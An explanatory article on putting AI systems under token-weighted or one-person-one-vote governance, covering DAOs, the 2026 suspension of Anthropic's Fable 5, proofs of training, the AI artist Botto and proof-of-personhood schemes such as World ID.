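# Governing AI Systems by Token or Ballot Vote: Representation, Privacy and Capture

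## What votes on AI systems are and how far they have got

A vote on an AI system lets people outside the developer's management decide matters such as which topics the system refuses, what its operator charges, or how the operator spends its money. Some projects hold these votes on a blockchain, a shared record that no single operator controls, and count them either by the number of tokens each voter holds or by person. The practice comes from cryptocurrency projects, which have used it since 2016. AI developers have tried it far less. A few networks that trade in AI services let their token holders vote on technical settings, and a few research projects have asked members of the public to choose principles for a chatbot. No large developer has given outside voters ongoing control over how its model behaves.

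### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep at once. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on which new entries are valid, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without controlling much of the network. On most public blockchains, anyone can read the entries, including votes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey edited by the computer scientists Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, points out that blockchains protect the correctness of a computation but do not by themselves keep it confidential.

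People use a blockchain through a wallet, which is software or a small device that stores a secret key. The wallet uses the key to create digital signatures, and the network accepts an instruction from an account only if it has the right signature. The signature proves that the sender controls the account, but not who the sender is or whether they have other accounts.

Accounts can hold tokens, which are transferable digital units recorded on the blockchain. A token may carry votes, a share of revenue or both, and its holder can usually sell it along with any votes it carries. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that executes its rules without an operator's approval. If its rule is to release funds when a majority votes yes, it makes the payment without a manager's signature, and no manager can refuse it.

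Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, make decisions by vote and carry out some of them through smart contracts. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies. Their members vote on proposals much as shareholders do, with influence proportional to the cryptocurrency they own, and a blockchain replaces the party that would otherwise count the votes.

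### One proposal, from forum post to execution

A hypothetical foundation runs a chatbot with 5 million users and lets token holders vote on how its model answers political questions. It has issued 100 million tokens, which trade at $1 each, and 20,000 people hold them. Holders cast 6 million tokens in a typical vote. The foundation has $20 million in its treasury.

Suppose a token holder wants the model to set out each main party's position when asked about elections, instead of declining to answer. The holder first posts a draft on the project's forum, where other members object, ask for different wording or ignore it. This discussion has no binding force in the code, but the people who take part shape the options that everyone else will vote on. The holder then submits a formal proposal, for which many DAOs require a minimum number of tokens to keep out spam.

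Next the voting software picks a moment in the ledger's history and reads every account's balance as of that moment. Without this step a holder could vote, move the tokens to a second account and vote again. Voting usually stays open for several days. Holders sign their choices with their wallets, either in blockchain transactions, which carry a fee, or off-chain on a platform such as Snapshot, which charges no transaction fee. When voting closes, the software adds up the tokens and checks whether they meet the quorum, the minimum number of votes that must be cast for the result to count. If holders vote with 6 million tokens and none abstain, a little over 3 million tokens, about 3 per cent of the supply, are enough to decide the result.

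Systems vary in how they carry out the result of a vote. Allen and colleagues describe a common pattern in which members vote on Snapshot and a "governor" contract then executes the result on-chain. The blockchains Tezos and Polkadot tie votes tightly to changes in their own code. The Bitcoin and Ethereum communities may use votes to coordinate, but nothing enforces the outcome automatically. Many DAOs also keep their treasury in a multisignature wallet, an account that requires a set number of named key holders to sign each transaction. Many also have a security council that can overturn a vote that looks like fraud or capture.

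So if the foundation's members had voted to spend $50,000, a blockchain contract could pay it directly. But a contract cannot carry out the proposal about elections, because the model runs on ordinary servers, where the contract cannot retrain it or edit its instructions. An engineer at the foundation has to do that, and the contract cannot force the engineer to do it.

### Counting tokens or counting people

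Under token-weighted voting, each token counts as one vote. The foundation's average holder has 5,000 tokens, so someone with a million tokens has as many votes as 200 average holders. Ballot voting gives each person one vote, whatever they own.

The argument for counting tokens is that people with more at stake in a system should have more say in it. Allen and colleagues report the standard complaint against this, that concentrated wealth becomes concentrated power. Token votes are easy to count because the ledger already shows every balance and nobody needs to know who is behind an account. A ballot needs some way to show that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise one person can vote from many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack.

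A token vote on an AI system can also exclude most of the people the system affects. Even if all 20,000 of the foundation's token holders use the chatbot, they make up only 0.4 per cent of its users. How the model talks about elections affects the other 99.6 per cent at least as much, but they have no say in a token vote. A ballot could include them, but only if the foundation first decides that users, not just holders, should vote.

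### The case for sharing control

Advocates of voting on AI systems start with who makes the decisions now. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "a handful of executives and officials" are making high-stakes choices about AI in private meetings, with no political accountability. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. These polls are good evidence that the public wants tighter control over AI companies, but poor evidence that people want to exercise that control by voting on models themselves, let alone by buying tokens. An ordinary statute could deliver all three measures in the polls.

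A second attraction is the public record. A company can change a model's instructions without telling anyone. Allen and colleagues suggest that if a community made such decisions on a blockchain, outsiders could audit a tamper-proof history of the principles it had chosen for a model and how they changed. That history would cover only the decisions, so it could not show whether the model follows them.

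The most prominent argument in 2026 is about shutting models down. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

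The order barred only foreign nationals from the models, although retellings often say the government switched them off for everybody. Anthropic disabled them for all customers because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

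Advocates of decentralised AI saw the events as support for their case. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) called the sequence of events "the entire argument for decentralized AI". Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing under users' own control, concluded that "the off-switch exists, and now we know who controls it." Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, is quoted in The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* as saying that people's access to AI is "at will". Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR Protocol, told the same outlet that Washington had shown it could ban any US-made internet product on a whim. Traders agreed for a few days. TAO, the token of the AI network Bittensor, rose by as much as 30 per cent within twelve hours but soon lost much of that gain.

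But this is an argument for spreading out the machines, and it does very little to support voting. If the hypothetical foundation had received the June order, even a unanimous vote of all 100 million tokens would not have released it from the duty to comply, because it has staff, servers and a legal address. An off switch stops working when many people hold copies of the model. Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm with a financial interest in the sector, conceded this to its clients. The first hedge it named was open weights, model parameters that anyone can download and run, which it said "require no crypto at all". Some blockchain-based training projects also split a model so that no participant holds all of it and nobody can revoke it. Galaxy judged such training networks to be orders of magnitude behind the frontier.

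Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly warned in The Defiant that cheap, ungated frontier AI would give hostile states offensive hacking ability. Removing the off switch also weakens the voters' own control. When a community votes to withdraw a model that is doing harm, somebody has to be able to withdraw it. If no government can stop the system, its members cannot either, so a designer has to trade off resistance to governments against control by members.

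### From The DAO to OpenAI's grants

The term DAO dates from the 1990s and became more widely used from 2013. Ethereum, a blockchain built to run smart contracts, made the idea practical when it launched in 2015. The first prominent example, named The DAO, opened on 30 April 2016 as an investment fund whose token holders would vote on which projects to finance. Within three weeks, more than 11,000 investors had put in over $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency.

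The fund lasted a few months. In early June programmers pointed out a flaw in the contract code, and by 14 June fixes were awaiting the members' approval. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, then worth about $50 million. The contract's rules held the money in a subsidiary account for 28 days, which gave the Ethereum community time to debate a response. On 20 July the community changed the blockchain so that investors could recover their funds. Dissenters kept the unaltered version running as Ethereum Classic. The fund's voting rules were too slow to protect it, and the decision that rescued the money was made outside those rules.

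DAOs survived this and went on to run protocols worth billions of dollars, but enthusiasm has faded. Weiss reports that in June 2026 Ali Yahya, a partner in Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, described the past ten years as "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". Brukhman replied that governance had turned out to be almost everywhere except on the blockchain. In the same month he cited the Anthropic order as a reason to build decentralised AI, another sign that the case for such networks does not depend on the case for votes.

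Experiments with public input into AI models developed mostly separately from this history. In 2023 OpenAI started a programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, that gave grants for experiments in collective decision-making about model behaviour. The Collective Constitutional AI project, with Anthropic's involvement, let participants suggest and vote on principles for a model's "constitution", the written list an AI system uses to judge answers during training. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than a baseline trained on standard ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind used language models to draft statements that people with differing views could accept. Inclusive.AI, one of the Democratic Inputs projects, took its voting rules from DAOs.

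Allen and colleagues report that public opinion shifted often during these experiments, that the selection of participants introduced bias, and that views on polarising issues were hard to combine. The hypothetical foundation chose nearly the hardest subject available by holding a vote on political answers.

### The position in 2026

Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of AI alignment, meaning whether models act on human values and avoid harm, "has been explored but not put into practice." Many of the survey's contributors study blockchains for a living and several work for blockchain companies, so they had little reason to understate the field's achievements. Of the causes they tentatively offer, the most plausible is that AI companies gain little by giving up control of their models. They also note that even the unusual corporate structures some of these companies adopted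 have bent under pressure from large investors and suppliers of computing power.

Token votes govern some AI projects but do not directly control the models. Bittensor, which pays contributors for AI work across many specialised "subnets", uses token-weighted voting for subnet governance and the distribution of rewards. Giza and Modulus Labs, whose networks use cryptographic proofs to check that a model produced a given output, were still exploring DAO structures when the survey appeared in August 2026. According to the survey, governance in all three covers only technical settings of the network, not the models. Botto, an AI artist managed by a DAO, is a working case that the survey does not list, and its art has sold for millions of dollars. A binding public vote on the political answers of a chatbot with millions of users remains hypothetical.

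## Choose what the vote decides and bind the AI system to the result

The hypothetical foundation's vote on political answers takes effect only if an engineer cooperates, but some other decisions about the same chatbot do not depend on an engineer. Before choosing voting rules, a designer should therefore ask who or what would carry out each result.

### What a vote can decide

| Decision | Example | What carries out the result |
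|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Which of this week's images goes to auction | Software that counts the votes, then whoever runs the sale |
| Training signals | Which of two answers is better | The developer's training software, once the developer connects it to the votes |
| Written behaviour rules | How the model answers questions about elections | An engineer, who edits the model's instructions or retrains it |
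| Testing and release | What score a model must reach before the public gets it | The developer, who holds the model until release |
| Spending | A $50,000 grant | A smart contract, or the key holders of a multisignature wallet |
| Network parameters | How a network divides rewards among contributors | The network's own code, if it reads the setting from the blockchain |

Some of these decisions suit a public vote better than others. Allen and colleagues doubt that a community could give meaningful input on the enormous body of data that a large model first learns from. They see more use for votes on fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adjusts how a model behaves. They would leave the number of layers in a network to engineers. Release falls in between, since voters would have to judge which tests matter and what score is good enough, and both questions are partly technical.

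The public is best suited to deciding questions about values, such as how a chatbot talks about elections, but a blockchain is least able to enforce those decisions. A smart contract can automatically pay a grant or change reward rates, but neither has much to do with such questions.

### Why a contract can pay but cannot retrain

The money in a smart contract is an entry in the ledger. When the foundation's contract pays out $50,000, every computer in the network runs the same code, which subtracts the sum from one balance and adds it to another. That change in the ledger is the payment, so no further step is needed.

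A model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, are files on servers outside the blockchain, so the contract cannot access them. Moving the model onto the blockchain would be impractical because every computer in the network repeats every computation, so a network of 1,000 computers would have to do the training 1,000 times.

The foundation could write a program that monitors the ledger and loads new instructions into the chatbot whenever a vote passes. This would save the operator some work, but a dishonest operator could turn the program off. A stronger version would run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement of the code it has run. Users could then check that the chatbot was using the instructions that won the vote. They would still have to trust the hardware, and Allen and colleagues note that attackers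 have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such environments. The method also works only for rules that an engineer can write as instructions. If the model doesn't follow its instructions on elections, somebody has to retrain it.

### A deposit against disobedience

Allen and colleagues propose, in outline, that a developer lose a deposit if it fails to prove that training followed the members' decision. If the foundation hired an outside laboratory to retrain its chatbot, the arrangement could work as follows.

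1. Members vote on something that a computer can check. "Set out each main party's position" is too vague, so they approve a starting model, a set of example answers and a training program. The contract stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each.
2. The laboratory locks $2 million in the contract and has 60 days to deliver.
3. It trains the model and publishes a commitment to the new weights, which is a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
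4. It submits a proof that the approved program, run on the approved examples from the approved starting model, produces exactly those weights.
5. If the proof is valid, the contract returns the deposit. If no valid proof arrives in time, the contract keeps the money, a penalty known as slashing.

The deposit has to come from whoever could disobey. If the foundation trained the model itself and took the deposit from its own $20 million treasury, the members would be fining themselves. A laboratory that cares only about money will comply when the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds what it gains by disobeying. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a $2 million deposit deters any disobedience worth less than $1.8 million. A political donor who offered the laboratory $3 million to keep the old answers would make disobedience profitable.

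Step 4 is the hard one. If a full proof would take too much computation, the contract can accept the laboratory's result provisionally and let others challenge it, as some blockchains already do for ordinary programs. Each side stores a fingerprint of its computer's memory after every step. The contract compares the two fingerprints at the midpoint. If they match, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The contract repeats the comparison on the half that contains the disagreement, and about 40 rounds narrow a trillion steps to a single disputed instruction. It then runs that instruction itself and penalises whichever side got it wrong.

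This procedure works poorly for training. A challenger needs the data and enough hardware to repeat the run. Graphics chips may also add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so two honest runs can end with slightly different weights. Engineers can force every machine to use the same order, or they can tolerate small differences. If they tolerate them, a cheat can alter the weights slightly without being caught, and Allen and colleagues point out that two models with nearly the same weights can behave differently.

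Even a perfect proof of training would show only that the laboratory followed the approved procedure. A model trained on exactly the approved examples may still give evasive answers to election questions that do not resemble them. The laboratory could also train the approved model, recover its deposit and go on serving the old one. To rule out that substitution, users need evidence that the answers come from the approved model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, can supply this evidence, but making one takes orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. A faster statistical check adds only milliseconds and detects a substituted model, but it does not yet protect against an operator who fabricates the whole record of the computation. In any case, the foundation should keep part of the deposit locked for as long as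 the laboratory runs the chatbot.

### How far proofs of training have come

A zero-knowledge proof would be ideal for step 4, since a contract can check one quickly and the laboratory can keep its weights private. But a full proof has to cover many thousands of small training updates. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *zkLLMPoT* that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take more than three months.

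Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic a year earlier, describing end-to-end proofs of fine-tuning as "feasible today" in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their claim covers only parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. The foundation needs only this kind of training because it wants to change how an existing chatbot handles one subject.

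Spot checks take much less computation than full proofs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds software to the training run that signs a record of each update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. The system then replays a random sample of the updates. If it replays 1 per cent of them, a single dishonest update has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected, but the chance that 500 dishonest updates all go undetected is below 1 per cent. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter run, it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

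These records are only as trustworthy as the program that signs them. In the fast version, that program runs in scrambled form on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but a laboratory with $2 million at stake has a much stronger reason to try any of these.

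Trusted hardware can do a similar job. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a sealed processor keeps the official copy of the model while an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy computation. The processor recomputes some of the updates on a schedule hidden from the chip, and it stops training if the results differ by more than a set tolerance.

The foundation could also pay someone to repeat the run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes another checking scheme, which cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining for networks of at most a few hundred thousand parameters. If that ratio held for a $10,000 fine-tuning run, the check would cost $15,000 to $23,000, which is little beside a $2 million deposit.

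Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing the finished model. The auditor first announces how it will score the model, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the questions and proves the score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

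This suits the foundation better than a proof of training, because its members care about how the chatbot answers and very little about how it learned to. They could vote for a minimum score on election questions that the laboratory has never seen. They would need an auditor they trust to choose the questions, and a score that a formula can compute, such as the probability the model assigns to a set of reference answers. The fairness of a long written answer is harder to score with a formula.

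In August 2026 Allen and colleagues judged that verifiable training lagged far behind what state-of-the-art models would require. The results published since, with spot checks on 2 billion parameters and test scores on 13 billion, have not changed that. A community that fine-tunes a small open model could reasonably try a deposit scheme now, but not one that wants to bind the developer of a leading model.

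### Published weights stay published

All of these methods assume that the developer still controls the model. Copies of published weights run on other people's hardware and have no connection to the contract. Members can later vote to withdraw their endorsement, cut off funding or release a corrected version, but neither a vote nor taking the developer's deposit will delete the copies.

Members can later reverse a vote to keep a model private, but not a vote to publish it. A designer should therefore hold release votes separately from votes on behaviour and set a higher threshold for them. Before publishing a model, the foundation could also offer it through its own servers for some months, while it can still withdraw it.

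Publication does have one advantage for self-government. Allen and colleagues suggest that different communities could each govern their own variant of an open model. Members who lost a vote on how the model answers political questions could then take a copy and fine-tune it to their own rules.

### Botto: a vote built into the machine

The AI artist Botto avoids much of the enforcement problem because its software takes in votes automatically. The artist Mario Klingemann designed it, and it has sold its work at auction since October 2021, normally one image a week. According to Botto's *Project Summary*, it works in 13-week periods. Members choose a theme for each period from a list that a language model proposes.

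Each week the software assembles random words and phrases into prompts, adds the theme and sends them to several open-source image generators. Botto's own figure for the output is up to 70,000 images a week. A separate taste model, trained on past votes to predict what members will like, picks 350 of them to show members. Fortune (2023) reported the same shortlist of 350 when the system made 4,000 to 8,000 images a week, so members then saw between 4 and 9 per cent of the output. At 70,000 images they see half of one per cent, so a model trained on past votes now narrows the selection far more before members see it.

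In July 2025 Botto added a slower way to make images. Language models draft an artistic idea, generate an image, criticise qualities such as its composition and "meme potential", then revise the prompt and repeat, typically for up to ten images. This method produces a few hundred images a week, which at first made up a sixth of the voting pool, according to Botto's *Creative Reasoning* page. Votes and comments help adjust later sessions.

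The pool holds 1,050 images. Members see two at a time in an app and pick the one they prefer. At the end of the week, one image goes to auction, the 349 with the fewest points drop out, and 350 new ones come in.

Members vote with points, which they get mainly by staking Botto's token, BOTTO. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* page gives the formula:

points for the week = tokens staked × share of the week remaining

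A member who has 10,000 tokens staked when the week begins gets 10,000 points, and one who stakes the same number halfway through gets 5,000. Unused points expire at the end of the week. Members can also get points from collectible passes or by supplying tokens to an exchange.

Votes update the taste model's predictions and make features of prompts that led to popular images more likely to recur. The image generators stay as their makers released them, but votes affect which ones Botto uses. Each generator's share of the new images rises or falls with the votes its images attract, and Botto drops a generator whose share falls below 5 per cent and does not recover in the voting. This lets voters replace one AI model with another without anyone having to make a proposal.

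Botto also counts the same votes in two ways. Extra points make an image more likely to reach the auction, but Botto's *FAQ* states that for training "all votes are equal regardless of weight". According to the art engine's documentation, which is a little less strict, 500 votes from separate people count for more in training than 2,000 from one person. A rich member can therefore buy influence over what Botto sells but much less over what it learns. The same rule gives more influence over training to anyone who can open many accounts.

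All of this remains under human control. Klingemann is the only person who works on the AI code, so members depend on him to make the changes they vote for. They have discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to remove that dependence.

### Who may vote at Botto, and what they earn

People without tokens may vote on Botto's images, but policy votes count tokens. Botto's documents conflict on who may vote on images. The *Governance* page says that members become eligible "provided they hold and stake" tokens. The FAQ and the pages on voting points describe the current rule, which gives 100 points a week to anyone who logs in, even with a social media account. The points page traces this allowance to a members' decision known as BIP-54. The *Voting* guide also mentions a minimum of 100 staked tokens, but the rewards page shows that this is the threshold for getting paid.

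Voters who meet the threshold share 40 per cent of auction revenue in proportion to the points they spend. If an image sold for $10,000, a member who had spent 1 per cent of that week's points would receive $40. Botto used to pay these voters in ether and now pays them in its own token. A further 10 per cent of revenue goes to members according to a reputation score. *BIP-83 (F): Reputation-based rewards* (hudsonsims.eth, 2025) proposed this rule, partly so that smaller holders could earn a greater say. Members approved it in October 2025, with 5.12 million tokens in favour and 101 against.

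Critics object that most members are doing data labelling, the routine work of rating outputs so that a model can learn from them, while a few large holders decide policy. Botto's *Active Rewards* page supports the first half of this objection by describing voting as "labor that helps train Botto". Critics also call the work unpaid, which is true for people who vote with only the free 100 points. Stakers are paid for the points they spend rather than for their time or care, so a large holder earns far more than a small one for the same time spent voting.

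Policy votes decide real matters. Holders rejected *BIP-78*, with 73.8 per cent of the tokens cast against it. The plan would in time have set aside 10 per cent of revenue for a wallet that an AI agent would eventually control. But people who vote on images but hold no tokens had no say in that decision. The rules also have not always bound the people running the project. In June 2026, MannyBotto asked members in *BIP-103* to retroactively approve some vote-bearing passes that had been issued without their consent.

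The closest thing to a reply came the same month in MannyBotto's *BIP-100*, which conceded that people can buy governance power and that this concentrates "decision making and rewards in fewer hands". It says that many large holders refrain from using their full power, but some still put so many votes on one image that they outweigh smaller holders. The proposal lets anyone with 10,000 staked tokens put voting points into a pool for others to use. If a pool earns 1,000 tokens, at least 50 go to buying and destroying BOTTO, and the creator and the voters split the rest. Members passed the plan with 2.97 million tokens in favour and none against.

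This spreads the labelling and the pay more widely, but it does little to address the complaint about policy. The pools cover votes on images, and whoever sets up a pool decides who may join and how to divide the earnings. Botto's training rule addresses the complaint better because it already limits what large holders can do to the model. For a vote on how a chatbot behaves, the foundation could copy that rule and leave out the token-weighted choice of winners.

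### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the public how their models should behave, but neither has bound itself to the answer. Each company decided which suggestions to accept and used a little of what it heard. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, drawing on the Collective Constitutional AI project. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages where respondents disagreed with it.

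A binding vote depends more on a company's commitment than on technology. As Allen and colleagues note, Anthropic publishes its constitution and uses it as a key part of training, so it could put a passage to a public vote and train the next model on the winning text. The company would have to make a promise that the public could hold it to, but it would not need a blockchain. Some participants in Inclusive.AI, one of the experiments OpenAI funded, doubted that their votes would change a model, and the programme did not oblige OpenAI to act on them.

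## Decide who may vote

A developer that bound itself to a public vote would first have to decide who counts as the public. Candidates include users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities, and Allen and colleagues treat the division of power among them as an unsolved problem. The hypothetical foundation has four realistic options: its token holders, its chatbot's users, the people affected by the chatbot's answers, and a random sample of the public.

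### Four possible electorates

The case for letting token holders vote rests on incentives. In a corporation, managers decide and shareholders bear the cost. *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of DAO research by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), says token voting merges the two roles, so holders who choose badly lose their own money. New holders also don't need anyone's approval to join.

Having money at risk is a good reason to let token holders decide how to spend the $20 million treasury, but a weak reason to let them decide what the chatbot says about elections. The average holder owns tokens worth $5,000, can lose no more than that, and can sell within minutes. A person who loses the chance to vote because the chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline can't escape the harm by selling tokens. Neither can a candidate who has never opened the app, if the chatbot repeats a false accusation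 against them. If slanted answers attract paying customers, the token's price may rise while the harm continues.

Holders don't always want the project to succeed, either. Balietti and colleagues point out that a trader can sell a token short, which is a bet on a falling price, and then vote for a damaging proposal. If the price falls by 20 per cent from $1, a voter who owns 50,000 of the foundation's tokens and has shorted 150,000 loses $10,000 on the tokens and makes $30,000 on the bet.

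Users know how the chatbot behaves, and the foundation can reach them in the app. At most 0.4 per cent of them could take part in a token vote. But a vote of users leaves out everyone who gave up on the chatbot because its answers were bad. Users may also want things that hurt other people. When a landlord screens applicants with an AI system, a vote of that system's users would include the landlord but not the rejected applicants.

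That problem leads to the third option, which is to give a vote to everyone the system affects. Austin argues that the public already lives with cyberattacks, damage to mental health and risks to children from AI, and that most people would refuse this trade if asked. This option is the most convincing of the four in principle, but the hardest to turn into a list of voters. The chatbot's answers about a national election affect every voter in the country, and its answers about vaccines affect nearly everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin noted in 2007 that the principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. In practice the foundation would have to set a rule, such as giving a vote to all adults in the countries where it offers the chatbot.

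A random sample of those adults could stand in for all of them. Each would have the same chance of a seat, and the foundation would have to find and check hundreds of people instead of millions.

### Who owns tokens

Surveys of cryptocurrency owners give a rough idea of who could vote with tokens. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 17 per cent of American adults said they had ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency, including 42 per cent of men under 30 and 17 per cent of women the same age. People who hold cryptocurrency as an investment also tend to be well off. The US Federal Reserve's household survey for 2021 found that 46 per cent of them had incomes of $100,000 or more, while 29 per cent had less than $50,000.

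Comparisons between countries are less reliable. A 2022 survey by Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, put ownership at 41 per cent in Brazil and Indonesia, 20 per cent in the United States and 18 per cent in Britain. The Federal Reserve's figure for Americans at about the same time was 12 per cent. Gemini also left out households with incomes under $14,000, which excluded few Americans but most Indonesians, so its figures for poorer countries are probably the most inflated.

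Holders of one AI project's token are a small subset of these owners, and there is no reason to expect them to be more like the average citizen. Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The foundation can't do that because the ledger records balances but not age, sex, income or country. It could fairly describe a token vote as the view of its investors, but not of the public.

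### Why a ballot has to check for duplicates

A Sybil attack, in which one person votes through many accounts, can decide a close ballot. Suppose 150,000 users vote to change the chatbot's political answers and 140,000 vote against. One opponent with 10,001 extra accounts can reverse the result. If an account needs only an email address, software can open that many cheaply. Token votes avoid this particular attack because splitting tokens among many accounts doesn't increase their total.

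Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL, calls voting by wealth "largely solved" and voting by person "largely unsolved". His paper *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) sets four goals for any proof of personhood: it should admit all real people and no bots, give everyone equal power, work correctly in a way people can verify, and protect privacy. Every existing method falls well short on at least one of these goals.

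**Identity documents.** The foundation could ask each voter for a passport or identity card and compare the photograph with a live image. Good forgeries and AI-generated faces will get some fake voters through, and a citizen of two countries can register twice with genuine papers. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Many more would reasonably hesitate to send a passport to a company that runs a chatbot, because the operator would hold their legal names alongside a record of who took part in a political vote. Passports with chips allow a more private check, because the issuing state has signed the data on the chip. A phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof that the signature is valid and that this passport has not yet voted, without revealing the name. But no document check can stop people from renting out their documents.

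**Vouching** means that existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person they know. Duniter, a currency project that Ford lists among the personhood schemes, requires at least five confirmations. Five colluding members can admit a person who doesn't exist, and they can then use five fake members to admit more. Designers respond by limiting how many people each member may confirm and by using software to find clusters with few links to everyone else, but a real village whose residents mostly know each other can look much like such a cluster. Vouching shuts out people with no friends in the network, which at the start is nearly everybody, and it creates a record of who knows whom. Members can also sell their confirmations.

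Ford proposed **in-person events** called "pseudonym parties" in 2008, on the principle that each person has only one body. Attendees gather in a closed-off area before a deadline, the doors shut, and each person receives one token on the way out. Holding every event at the same time prevents anyone from attending two. This method requires the least personal data because nobody has to give a name or a scan. Encointer, a project in Zurich, already runs periodic synchronised meetings of this kind.

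The foundation would need 25,000 simultaneous events to check 5 million users in groups of 200. People who are ill, at work, caring for children or far from a venue would miss them, and a dishonest organiser could report 200 attendees when 20 came. An attendee can also sell the token at the door. Ford's newer design tries to prevent such sales by letting people use a private booth to make fake credentials that look the same as the real one.

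Idena, an online version of these events, shows how the rental market can take over. Its members log in at the same time and have two minutes to solve puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In a case study of the network from 2019 to 2022, which Ford summarises, the puzzles appeared to keep automated accounts out. But pools came to dominate the network by paying real people to act as puppets, and the operators profited from knowing more than the people they paid. Tests of personhood don't prevent this, because every account in such a pool passes them. AI models have also become much better at reading images since 2022, so designers should no longer count on the puzzles to keep automated accounts out.

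### Biometric enrolment and World's record

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to give each person exactly one digital identity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. Its three levels of checking are a selfie, a government document, and an iris scan at a device called an Orb, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Whoever uses World ID chooses the level. A binding vote would need the Orb, because World's "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to one, as EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported in October.

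The Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a string of digits, the iris code. The system compares the new code with all earlier ones and refuses to register the person if it finds a match. After registration, the person's phone holds a secret. For each vote, the phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to a registered person, along with a number unique to that person and vote. If the person tries to vote again, the phone produces the same number, and the software rejects the second vote.

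If the system misses a match, one person gets two identities. If it finds a match that isn't there, it turns away an honest newcomer, and this error becomes more likely as the database grows. If two different people's codes have a one in a billion chance of matching, a newcomer whose code the system compares with 18 million others has a 1.8 per cent chance of rejection. If the chance of a match is one in a trillion, the chance of rejection falls to about one in 55,000.

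By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million of the more than 39 million people in World's network, according to a World Foundation press release (2026). Those verified make up about 0.2 per cent of humanity. If the 5 million users were no more likely than anyone else to have an Orb-verified identity, only about 11,000 of them could vote, fewer than the 20,000 token holders. Chatbot users are probably more likely than average to have one, but far more of them would need one before this electorate resembled the user base.

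Coverage is also uneven and hardly growing. Axios reported a total of 17.9 million people in April, about 1.1 million of them in North America. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June and said it would shrink in most markets and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

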